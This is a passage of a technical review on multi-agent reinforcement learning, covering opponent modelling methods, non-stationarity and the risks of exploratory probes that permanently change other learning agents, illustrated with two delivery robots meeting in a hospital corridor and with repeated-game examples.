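# Learning about other agents' behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning while keeping exploration within safety limits

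## Learning, exploration and safety when other agents are present

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be any program that observes, decides and acts, such as a trading system, a player in a video game or a robot. How well each agent does depends on what the others do, so an agent that can predict the others tends to do better. Often, though, it can learn to predict them only by acting and watching how they respond. Those actions may hurt someone, and they may change the behaviour the agent wanted to learn about. Research on safe exploration among other agents deals with these risks.

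Suppose two delivery robots from different manufacturers, A and B, reach opposite ends of a narrow hospital service corridor at the same time. A has often watched B drive along empty corridors but cannot predict whether B will yield, because B has never had to. A can wait, but this is slow and shows only how B behaves when others wait. A can instead move first and find out whether B backs out. If B keeps coming, the robots will jam or collide, perhaps with a nurse's trolley behind them. If B is also learning, it may treat A from then on as a robot that always pushes in.

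Researchers use simulated corridors of this kind as test cases. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes one with four agents at each end, all trying to reach the opposite end, and a reward based on distance from the goal. Near the entrance, agents that only pursue this reward collide more often and stall the whole team, so at least one must take a detour that temporarily lowers its reward.

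### From one learner to several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from the results of its own actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes this as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It normally doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities at the start.

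It therefore has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, even when another action looks better on present evidence. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks the apparently best action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Exploration is risky even for a lone agent. The textbook's example is a Mars rover that can return to base down a steep slope, with an even chance of falling off a cliff, or by a longer road with smaller risks. Learning those odds by trial means wrecking some rovers, but the slope stays the same from one attempt to the next.

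For several agents the standard model is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. It is a tuple (I, S, {Aᵢ}, {Rᵢ}, T, μ):

- I is the set of agents, here robots A and B.
- S is the set of states, such as the positions of both robots. Some states may end the episode, meaning one complete run of the game.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: go forward, wait, back up. One action from every agent makes up a joint action.
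- Rᵢ is agent i's reward function, which depends on the state, the joint action and the state that follows.
- T gives the transition probabilities: T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- μ is the probability distribution of the starting state.

At each step, all agents observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. Each follows its own policy πᵢ, which may depend on the whole history of states and joint actions. The agents may all receive the same reward, as a team does, have opposed rewards that sum to zero, or have partly conflicting interests, like the two robots. The tuple does not include the policies, so an agent that knew everything in it would still not know how the others were going to act.

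From A's side, B's policy works like part of the environment. If i is the learner and j the other agent, the transition probabilities that i experiences are

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ πⱼ(aⱼ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ),

where the sum runs over j's actions. The corridor itself, T, never changes. But when j learns, πⱼ changes, and Tᵢ changes with it. Suppose B yields nine times out of ten in the first week, and A learns to push in. B then loses time by yielding, adjusts, and by the third week yields only twice in ten. A's records from the first week now mislead it, and A's own pushing brought the change about.

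Researchers call this non-stationarity. Albrecht and colleagues point out that even a lone learner faces a mild form of it, because the value of an action depends on later actions and the learner's own policy keeps changing. With several learners, the usual conditions mostly no longer guarantee convergence. The known convergence proofs cover restricted classes of games, in some cases only games with two agents and two actions each.

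Agents can learn faster when they predict what other agents will do. In one of the textbook's experiments, two agents on a grid had to collect two items, one of which they could only collect together. Agents that treated each other as part of the environment took about 600,000 training steps to reach the best joint policy. Agents that counted each other's past actions in each state, and used those counts to choose their own actions, took about 500,000.

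### What a good prediction is worth

The game of Chicken shows what A can gain and lose. The textbook's version has two vehicles on a collision course, but the same payoffs apply equally well to two robots in a corridor. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most given the other agents' policies. If B goes, A should yield, which earns 2 rather than 0. If B yields, A should go, which earns 7 rather than 6. For a single meeting, all A needs to know about B is the probability q that B yields. Going earns A 7q on average and yielding earns 2 + 4q, so A should go if it believes q is above two thirds.

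The robots cannot work out which of them should go from the payoffs alone. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. This game has three: A goes and B yields, B goes and A yields, or each goes with probability one third, which earns each about 4.67. If each robot plays its part in the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff, both go and both earn nothing. When several equilibria exist, the agents have to settle on the same one, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, identified as a difficulty that a lone learner never faces.

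A can also choose a policy without predicting what B will do. Its maximin value is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever B does. If A goes with probability x and B always goes, A earns 2(1 − x), which is largest when x is zero. Always yielding therefore guarantees 2, and no other policy guarantees as much. When A explores by going, it risks those 2 points.

### Probing another agent

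*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines an agent model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about another agent, such as its next action, its goal, or whether its behaviour belongs to a class like "aggressive". The modelling agent makes predictions about the modelled agent. A probe is an action that the modelling agent takes at least partly to learn how the modelled agent responds.

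An agent can learn some things about another agent without probing it, but the relevant behaviour often appears only in direct interaction. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) makes this argument for agents built on large language models. In its first experiment, one such agent repeatedly chooses between two peers with unknown success rates and has to work out which is better. Each choice is a probe that risks little, at worst giving one task to the weaker peer. As long as the sampling does not change the success rates, this is ordinary exploration, and more samples give a better estimate.

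B in the corridor does react. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier list four things that a learner among other learners must consider when choosing an action: what it will learn about the environment, what it will learn about the other agents' strategies, the immediate reward, and the effect on the others' future behaviour. A lone learner has to consider only the environment and the reward. Probing another agent is different in kind from sampling a passive environment because the action that produces a data point can also change how that agent behaves later.

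The effect of a probe on B also persists after a reset. When a rover is wrecked, the next episode begins with an intact rover and the same slope. Resetting the two robots returns them to their ends of the corridor, but B keeps whatever it has learned, so A cannot repeat its first probe under the same conditions. The resulting loss can be large. Suppose B follows a grim trigger, yielding until A first pushes in and going at every meeting after that. Over a hundred meetings, A would earn 600 by always yielding. If A pushes in at the first meeting, it earns 7 there and at most 2 at each of the other ninety-nine, for a total of at most 205. Against a B that always yields, A would earn 700 by pushing in every time, but A cannot tell which kind of B it faces until it pushes.

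Few partners are likely to be as unforgiving as a grim trigger. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) acknowledge that grim triggers may seem unrealistic where agents are supposed to cooperate. But they think a milder version is plausible, in which an agent switches to a cautious and worse strategy after its partner's first moves fall short of what it expected.

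Albrecht and Stone's survey lists "safe and efficient model exploration" among nine open problems in the field. Exploratory actions can improve predictions but may also change the modelled agents in unintended ways. Albrecht and Stone trace the recognition of this problem to David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch's *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally* (1998), which evaluated each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of the opponent. They found that the problem had received relatively little attention in the two decades between that paper and their survey. Existing solutions searched through possible sequences of actions and responses, but the computation required grows exponentially, making them impractical in complex settings. Neighbouring fields such as experimental design offered limited help because they usually assume that the cost of a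 query and its possible outcomes are known beforehand, whereas A cannot know the long-run consequences of pushing in before it does so. Most methods for recognising another agent's plan avoided the problem by assuming that the observer never interacts with the agent it observes.

Common training methods explore without regard for the consequences. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms that learn the values of actions still explore at random. With an exploration rate (ε) of 0.05 and two actions to choose from, a robot that currently prefers to yield will instead go at one meeting in forty on average. The chance that it does so at least once in a hundred meetings is about 92 per cent, and once is enough to set off a grim trigger.

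### Limits on exploration

A safety limit is a stated bound on exploration, and researchers use three kinds. A minimum payoff keeps the learner's expected return above a floor, often its maximin value or slightly less. This protects the learner and its owner. A set of forbidden states rules out certain situations at every step, such as two moving robots being within half a metre of each other. This protects everyone whose safety the designer wrote into the set, including bystanders. A cap on expected harm allows bad events but limits their average total. This protects those whose harm the designer chose to count, as a group and over many episodes.

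Which of these meanings "safe" has depends on the literature. When Albrecht and Stone discuss using models safely, they mean that other agents should not be able to exploit a learner whose model is wrong. This does not protect the other agents from the learner. In the table above, when A pushes in and B yields, A earns 7, well above its floor of 2, while B's payoff falls from 6 to 2. The table also leaves out any effect on the nurse with the trolley.

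In safe reinforcement learning, the designer measures harm separately from reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual constraint, in which each action incurs a cost c as well as a reward, and the expected discounted sum of costs, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, must not exceed a threshold d. A robot with a cap of 0.01 expected collisions per episode can therefore collide a hundred times in ten thousand episodes and still comply. A stricter constraint requires the cost to stay below its threshold at every step. This is hard for learning algorithms to meet on their own, so designers often add a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. Kushwaha and colleagues consider the single-agent theory relatively well studied and the multi-agent theory young, with many open problems.

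A safety limit may cover the finished policy, the training that produced it, or both. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of their field as both. A robot that never collides once it is on sale may have learned this through thousands of collisions, and if it trained among real robots, those collisions affected them too. Careful training also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is safe if the robot never met an aggressive B during training.

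Training in simulation avoids much of the harm, and learning takes so much practice that simulation is hard to do without. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that learning with neural networks usually takes millions of interactions even on relatively simple problems. At thirty seconds each, a million corridor meetings would take nearly a year without a break. But a simulated B follows whatever rule its programmer gave it, so A can learn nothing beyond that rule, however often it probes. A still has to find out in the hospital how the real B responds to a push and how it behaves afterwards.

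Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raised a similar concern about AI systems in general in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They warned that developers were building and testing systems in isolation although the systems would soon interact, and that systems that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops nobody predicted. If both delivery robots keep learning on the job, they will keep making probes after they leave the simulator, and a limit that applied only in the simulator won't cover those probes.

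## How an agent models others that are also learning

An agent model predicts another agent's behaviour from past interactions, and the methods for building one differ mostly in what they assume about how that behaviour changes. If robot B followed a fixed rule, robot A could collect observations until its predictions were good enough. But B learns, so some of A's observations no longer match how B behaves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this problem policy drift.

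According to Albrecht and Stone, early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the complexity of tracking changes, while more of the later methods allow some adaptation.

### Counting actions

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each agent treats the other as a fixed probability distribution over actions. The input is the list of the other agent's past actions, and the output is a probability for each action a:

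q(a) = N(a) / t,

where N(a) is the number of times the other agent has chosen a in t meetings. After each meeting the agent updates the count, then plays its best response to the new q.

The estimate gives old and recent observations equal weight, so it reacts slowly when B's behaviour changes. Suppose B yielded at 90 of the first 100 meetings and from then on yields at only one in five. With the payoffs of Chicken, A should go only if B yields more than two thirds of the time. A's estimate takes about fifty more meetings to fall to that threshold. Until then, A keeps going and earns an average of 1.4 per meeting, while yielding would have earned 2.8.

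A can forget old data. If it counts only the last twenty meetings, its estimate crosses the threshold after about seven, but the estimate is also noisier. Against a steady B that yields 80 per cent of the time, a twenty-meeting estimate falls below two thirds about 9 per cent of the time by chance, and A then holds back unnecessarily. A decay factor, which Albrecht and Stone report from work on poker, forgets more smoothly by reducing the weight of all earlier observations each time a new one is added.

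The same choice comes up with much larger models. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) fits neural networks to other agents' behaviour and considers training them on either a sliding window of recent training iterations or only the previous batch. Using only the previous batch keeps the data for modelling separate from the data for improving the policy, but leaves the model one iteration behind.

Fictitious play has also been adapted to language models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), an agent negotiates repeatedly with the same opponent, and a second language model reads the transcripts and imitates the opponent. This avoids retraining a model after every round, which would take too much data and time. The second model imitates the opponent's average behaviour over time, as if that behaviour were stationary. The paper justifies this with a proposition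 that the learner can still adapt to an opponent whose policy varies. In the corridor, a plain average does adapt, but only after fifty meetings.

### Conditioning on recent joint actions

An agent can seem to drift when it is reacting to another agent by a fixed rule. Suppose B always copies A's last move, going if A went and yielding if A yielded. If A goes more often each month, B will yield less often each month. If A only counts how often B yields, B will seem to be changing, although its rule has stayed the same.

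A can catch this by keeping separate counts for separate circumstances. Let h be the last k joint actions. The model is then

q(a | h) = N(h, a) / N(h),

where N(h) is the number of times h has occurred and N(h, a) the number of times B followed it with a. The update still adds one to a count. The assumption is now that B's reaction to recent events stays fixed, which is exactly true of a memory-bounded agent whose memory is no longer than k.

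Longer memories need far more data. The two robots have four possible joint actions, so k = 1 gives four sets of counts and k = 5 gives 1,024, most of which A will rarely or never use. If k is too small, the model leaves out earlier actions that B is reacting to. Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Chakraborty and Stone that keeps counts for several lengths at once and predicts with the shortest one that does nearly as well as the longest. Another method tries different subsets of the recent history and uses whichever gives the most certain prediction.

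Even when the model can represent B's rule, A may lack the data to learn it. Suppose B plays a grim trigger, yielding if both robots yielded last time and going otherwise. A model with k = 1 can represent this rule, but until A first pushes in, it has no observations of how B behaves after a push.

No fixed memory length k describes an agent that is learning. As Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a learning agent in effect has unbounded memory, because everything it has experienced has shaped its current policy.

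### Reasoning over types

Counting from nothing takes many meetings. If A has some idea of the robots it might meet, it can start from a list of types. Each type is a complete hypothesis about B, in effect a program that takes the history and returns a probability for each of B's actions. A gives every type θ a prior probability P(θ) and updates it by Bayes' rule. After history H,

P(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H | θ′),

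where the sum runs over all the types on the list. In the standard version, the likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities that θ assigned to the actions B actually took.

Suppose B pulls over to the left or right wall when it yields, and A wants to predict which. Type θ₁ goes left with probability 0.9 and type θ₂ with probability 0.4. A gives them equal priors, then sees left, left, right. The likelihoods are

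- θ₁: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
- θ₂: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096

The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability of θ₁ is 0.081 / 0.177, or about 0.46. It was 0.84 after the two lefts, and the single right lowered it that much because a right is six times as likely under θ₂ as under θ₁. Agent A weights each type's prediction by that type's posterior, so it predicts left next time with probability 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.4, or about 0.63.

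Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, proved that A's predictions of future play eventually become as accurate as one likes if B keeps one type throughout, the list contains that type, and no type starts with probability zero. A may still never find out which type B is. In one of their examples, the other agent cooperates until the learner defects, then switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. After the switch, both types behave identically, so the learner can predict perfectly without being able to tell them apart.

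The theorem requires B to keep one type, but the type itself may learn, since its actions can depend on the whole history. A can therefore include "B is a Q-learner" on its list. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s, and after receiving reward r and reaching state s′ it updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. It chooses its actions by the ε-greedy rule.

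A would not normally know B's learning rate α, discount factor γ or exploration rate ε. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) presents a way to estimate them alongside the type. After each observation, the modelling agent picks one or more types, re-estimates their parameters, for example by searching for the values that make the history most likely, and then updates the posterior as usual. Changing α or γ invalidates the simulated learner's Q-values, so the modelling agent may have to replay the history to rebuild them before the update. In tests on a grid where agents had to team up to collect items, re-estimating a single type at each step was enough for good performance.

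The method assumes that the modelling agent has all the information that affects the other agent's decisions. If the other agent is a Q-learner, this includes its rewards, and A is unlikely to know what rewards another manufacturer's robot receives for its trips.

Modelling B with types works less well when B changes in a way that no type describes. If B behaves like θ₁ for a hundred meetings and then like θ₂, it takes about 73 more meetings on average for the two types to become equally probable. If the types rule out some actions, the posterior can become undefined. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy also studied a likelihood that adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which gives θ₁ a posterior of 1.9 / 3.3, or about 0.58, in the example above. This version can track an agent that switches between types, but their proof covers only types that hardly overlap and hardly randomise.

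### Neural models

It is impossible to list every type of opponent in a complicated game, so researchers turned to neural networks that learn which information is useful. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early example, the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. One part of the network processes the state, and another processes features of the opponent, such as how often it has made each kind of move and what it did last. The network outputs a Q-value for each of the agent's own actions but does not explicitly predict the opponent's actions.

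In one version, several "expert" networks each estimate the Q-values, and a gating network uses the opponent's features to weight them:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the error in Q, so different experts can come to suit different styles of opponent.

He and colleagues tested this in a simple football game against a rule-based opponent that randomly picked an attacking or a defensive mode before each game. Near the end of training, the version with experts earned 0.675 on average, and an ordinary DQN earned 0.616. The gain came against the attacking mode, where the expert version earned 0.870 and the ordinary network 0.811. Against the defensive mode, the ordinary network was slightly ahead, by 0.498 to 0.486. The opponent changed modes between games but never learned, so the experiment tested recognition of known styles, not adaptation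 to an opponent whose behaviour drifts.

Later networks learned a summary of the other agent instead of relying on hand-picked features. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced LIAM, in which an encoder compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from that list, so the encoder has to capture information about the other agent. In a communication task, only the modelled agent could see the modelling agent's colour. After ten steps, LIAM identified both that colour and the modelled agent's action with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

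The original LIAM assumed that the other agents used policies from a fixed set, according to *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025). The paper extends LIAM so that every agent learns and has its own encoder and decoder.

### Inferring the partner during an episode

All of these networks store what they have learned in their weights, which change slowly. A sequence model can also adapt through its input, which includes a growing record of the episode. If the model has learned to use such records, its behaviour changes as the record grows, while its weights stay the same. *StratFormer* (Caen et al., 2026) uses this in games with hidden information, where its network attends to the opponent's past behaviour and adjusts without further training during play.

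Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, examined where the ability comes from. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Their agents played half of their 100-round episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from how the partner played.

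Agents trained in this mixture learned to identify a fixed partner and move to a best response within the episode. They also learned to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learner, they ended up defecting. Because the agents trained in the mixture adapted to their partners, a partner could learn to extort them.

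In-context inference works to the extent that new partners resemble those in training. It also follows a partner's moves only within one episode, but many learners change their policies between episodes. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the policy a record of many episodes, long enough to contain evidence of the other agents' learning. Their method does not need access to the other agents' policies or learning rules, but it assumes that the rules stay constant while the policies change.

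A typical learner updates its policy on a batch of many episodes, so a single action by the modelling agent barely changes that policy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use a training rule that adds up these small effects across the batch, because averaging them would make the signal vanish as batches grow.

### Modelling the other agent's next learning step

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, predicts the other agent's next update directly. Let θᵢ and θⱼ now stand for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and Vᵢ and Vⱼ for their expected returns, which depend on both policies. A naive learner i takes a small step in the direction that most increases its own return, as if j were going to stay put:

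θᵢ ← θᵢ + δ ∇ᵢVᵢ,

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ and δ is the step size.

A LOLA learner assumes that j is about to take such a step too, Δθⱼ = η ∇ⱼVⱼ, and tries to increase the return it will have afterwards, Vᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ + Δθⱼ). For a small step this is roughly Vᵢ + (Δθⱼ)ᵀ ∇ⱼVᵢ. Since Δθⱼ depends on θᵢ, agent i can differentiate through it, which gives

θᵢ ← θᵢ + δ ∇ᵢVᵢ + δη (∇ⱼVᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢ∇ⱼVⱼ.

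The last factor measures how a change in i's policy would alter the direction in which j learns. The factor before it, ∇ⱼVᵢ, measures how a change in j's policy would affect Vᵢ. Together they push i towards policies that lead j to learn behaviour that benefits i.

In the corridor example, let x and y be the probabilities that A and B go. With the payoffs of Chicken, A's expected payoff is 6 + x − 4y − 3xy, and B's is the same with x and y exchanged. In the equilibrium where each goes one third of the time, A's own gradient, 1 − 3y, is zero, so a naive A does not change its policy. LOLA adds the term 3η(4 + 3x), which is positive, so A goes more often because the term accounts for B learning to yield in response. If B is a naive learner, it does learn to yield, and A ends up always going and earning 7 while B earns 2. If B is an identical robot that also uses LOLA, with η = 0.1, both go more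 and more often until both always go and earn nothing.

To compute the update exactly, A must know B's policy parameters, how B's return depends on both policies, and B's learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version in which A instead estimates B's parameters by finding the policy that makes B's observed actions most likely. A keeps refitting this estimate to the most recent data.

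The first test of LOLA was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. With exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. The benefit was smaller when LOLA learners had to estimate each other's parameters. In a grid game, an agent gained a point for picking up any coin, but the other agent lost two points if the coin was of that other agent's colour. LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60 per cent when they estimated them. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

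LOLA's weak point is its assumption that the other agent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes LOLA inconsistent when the other agent learns differently, including when both agents use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same assumption, because each agent presses ahead expecting the other to give way, as the two robots did above. The paper's remedy restores a term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped from the gradient.

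### Simulating the other agent's reasoning

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, avoid committing to one learning rule. Their agent simulates several stages of adaptation by the opponent and then checks which of them fits its recent actions. It first plays against a range of opponents and uses the data to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and both agents' rewards. After that it works as follows:

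1. Fit a level-0 model to the opponent's observed actions.
2. In the environment model, let the agent act on its level-0 prediction. For each action open to the opponent, try out random continuations and find the action that leads to the highest return for the opponent.
3. Train a copy of the level-0 model to choose those actions. This level-1 model represents an opponent that has adapted to an agent expecting level 0.
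4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain higher levels.
5. Weight the levels by Bayes' rule according to how well each one predicts the opponent's latest actions, and use the weighted mixture as the agent model.

The weight stays on level 0 if B keeps its old habits, but shifts to higher levels if B starts to exploit A's expectations. The simulation requires the opponent's rewards. The agent can work these out from its own rewards in a zero-sum game or a team, but in other games Yu and colleagues assume access to them while collecting the training data. Errors also accumulate from level to level.

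Yu and colleagues tested the method with a goalkeeper facing a striker in a football simulator. The striker either kept a fixed policy, learned during play, or learned while also predicting the goalkeeper's actions. The table gives the goalkeeper's win rates as percentages. PPO is a standard algorithm with no opponent model, and Meta-MAPG trains an agent in advance to adapt to learning opponents.

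| Goalkeeper's method | Fixed striker | Learning striker | Learning and predicting striker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-Based Opponent Modeling | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| PPO | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| LOLA variant | 33.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 |

Yu and colleagues also tested the agent without the higher levels, keeping only the model of observed actions. In these games, it did about as well as the full version against fixed opponents but worse against opponents whose behaviour changed as they learned.

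### How the methods cope with drift

| Method | Assumption about change | What happens when the partner drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Action counts | The partner's action probabilities are fixed | The estimate lags; forgetting old data shortens the lag but adds noise |
| Counts given the last k joint actions | The partner's reactions are fixed | The model follows reactions but lags behind learning |
| Types | The partner keeps one type, which may itself learn | Predictions stay good if a listed type learns as the partner does |
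| Opponent network or LIAM | The partner resembles those met in training | The model recognises familiar behaviour; new behaviour requires retraining |
| In-context inference | The partner resembles the training population | The agent adapts within the episode, without retraining |
| LOLA | The partner takes a gradient step of known size | The agent anticipates the change, or misjudges it if the partner learns differently |
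| Recursive simulation | The partner moves towards better responses | Weight shifts to the level that fits recent actions |

Methods that anticipate how other agents will change, such as LOLA and recursive simulation, need the most information. They suit simulators, or teams whose designers can share policies and rewards. Two delivery robots from competing manufacturers share neither, so more realistic methods for them are counts that give less weight to old observations, a short list of possible agent types, and in-context inference. All of these respond to a change only after it has begun to show in the other agent's behaviour.

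### When does a model pay off?

Modelling another agent takes computation and adds a source of error, so it may not improve results. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied when it does, using a game in which two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each agent can see only up to two cells away in thick fog, or five in thin fog. One map has five pieces of food close together, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Equally good players would each get half the food on average.

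The agent model takes up to fifty past observations and produces a heat map of where the opponent is probably heading. After each game, the training procedure labels the record with the places where the opponent ended up. Petran and Edelkamp first trained the model on games between simple rule-based players, because a DQN that receives a useless heat map early in training learns to ignore it permanently. The baseline was the same DQN without the heat map. Both DQNs trained for 30,000 games against a greedy opponent that heads for the nearest food, with three runs for each setting.

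They then played two more opponents. One heads for a randomly chosen piece of food. The other, a tracker, sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learner to keep the learner from getting it. The table shows how much more food the agent with the model collected per game than the baseline on the scattered map. The two right-hand columns differ in how many steps of real reward the learner used in each update. With one step, the baseline often failed to learn properly.

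| Opponent | Fog | Three-step updates | One-step updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | thick | +0.64 ± 0.20 | +0.71 ± 0.08 |
| Greedy | thin | +0.41 ± 0.07 | +1.50 ± 0.26 |
| Random choice | thick | +0.31 ± 0.31 | +0.66 ± 0.05 |
| Random choice | thin | +0.52 ± 0.10 | +1.16 ± 0.05 |
| Tracker | thick | +0.12 ± 0.39 | +0.52 ± 0.13 |
| Tracker | thin | +0.02 ± 0.09 | +1.13 ± 0.27 |

With three-step updates, the agent with the model collected 95 to 99.9 per cent of an equal share against the greedy opponent, while the baseline collected 77 to 88 per cent. No run with the model collapsed, but one baseline run with one-step updates in thick fog collapsed completely and is omitted from the table.

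Modelling gave no clear benefit against the tracker once the baseline had trained well. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a food-seeking opponent's movements can reveal where on the map it is heading, but the tracker targets the learner, which already knows where it is going. The model also added little on the map with food close together, because an agent that loses one piece of food there can soon find another. When the baseline reached at least 90 per cent of an equal share on that map, the model's advantage over it against the greedy opponent was at most 0.23.

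Simpler information sometimes provided the same benefit. When both learners also received a map of where they believed the food and the opponent were, the advantage against the greedy opponent in thin fog fell from 0.96 to 0.04, averaged over both kinds of update. In thick fog, it remained at 0.60.

To test whether the agents were using the predictions, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the heat map after training. On the scattered map in thick fog, with three-step updates, the agent's score against the greedy opponent fell from 3.33 to 2.23, below the baseline. The unfamiliar blank input may have caused some of the drop. On the other map in thick fog, with one-step updates, blanking reduced the advantage only from 0.57 to 0.53. There the extra module had made training more stable, and the agent no longer needed its predictions.

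None of the three opponents learned, so the study measures how much a model helps when the other agent follows a fixed rule. Petran and Edelkamp had tried training agents against each other in an earlier version of the game without fog, but the training did not converge.

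## How one exploratory action can change another agent for good

The opponents in Petran and Edelkamp's food game followed the same rules whatever the learner did, so a bad move lost the learner some food but had no later effect. When the other agent reacts to the learner, a single move can lower the learner's rewards from then on. The standard example is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other side deviates once and then punishing it forever.

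### Testing for grim trigger

These are typical payoffs for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the learner's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the learner and its partner play 100 rounds, and the partner either always cooperates, plays tit-for-tat or plays grim trigger. As long as the learner cooperates, it cannot tell which strategy it faces, because a partner using any of the three would cooperate in every round. To find out, it can defect in round one and cooperate in round two. If the partner cooperates in round two, it is an unconditional cooperator, and the learner can safely defect from round three on. If the partner defects in round two, the learner cooperates again in round three. Tit-for-tat cooperates in that round and grim trigger defects, so the learner can play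 the best response from round four. The totals below ignore the small extra gain from defecting in the last round.

| Partner | Learner always cooperates | Learner runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 498 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 299 |
| Grim trigger | 300 | 102 |

The test reduces the learner's score by one point against tit-for-tat and by 198 points against grim trigger. After testing grim trigger, the learner has an exact model of its partner, but that partner will never cooperate with it again. Whether the test is worth the risk depends on how likely the learner is to be facing each partner.

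Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, point out that a learner cannot detect grim trigger without defecting, and that after defecting it cannot get back to mutual cooperation. Although the punishment is permanent, they class grim trigger as a memory-bounded agent with a memory of one round, because once it has started to punish, its own defection in one round is enough to make it defect in the next.

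### A game in which every first move is a gamble

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner can skip the test and keep its 300 points. Loftin and Oliehoek built a game without this option. The learner has two actions and its partner has three. The table shows the learner's payoffs.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b₁ until the learner plays a₂, then plays b₃ forever. Another plays b₂ until the learner plays a₁, then plays b₃ forever. A learner that knew which partner it had would earn 2 in every round.

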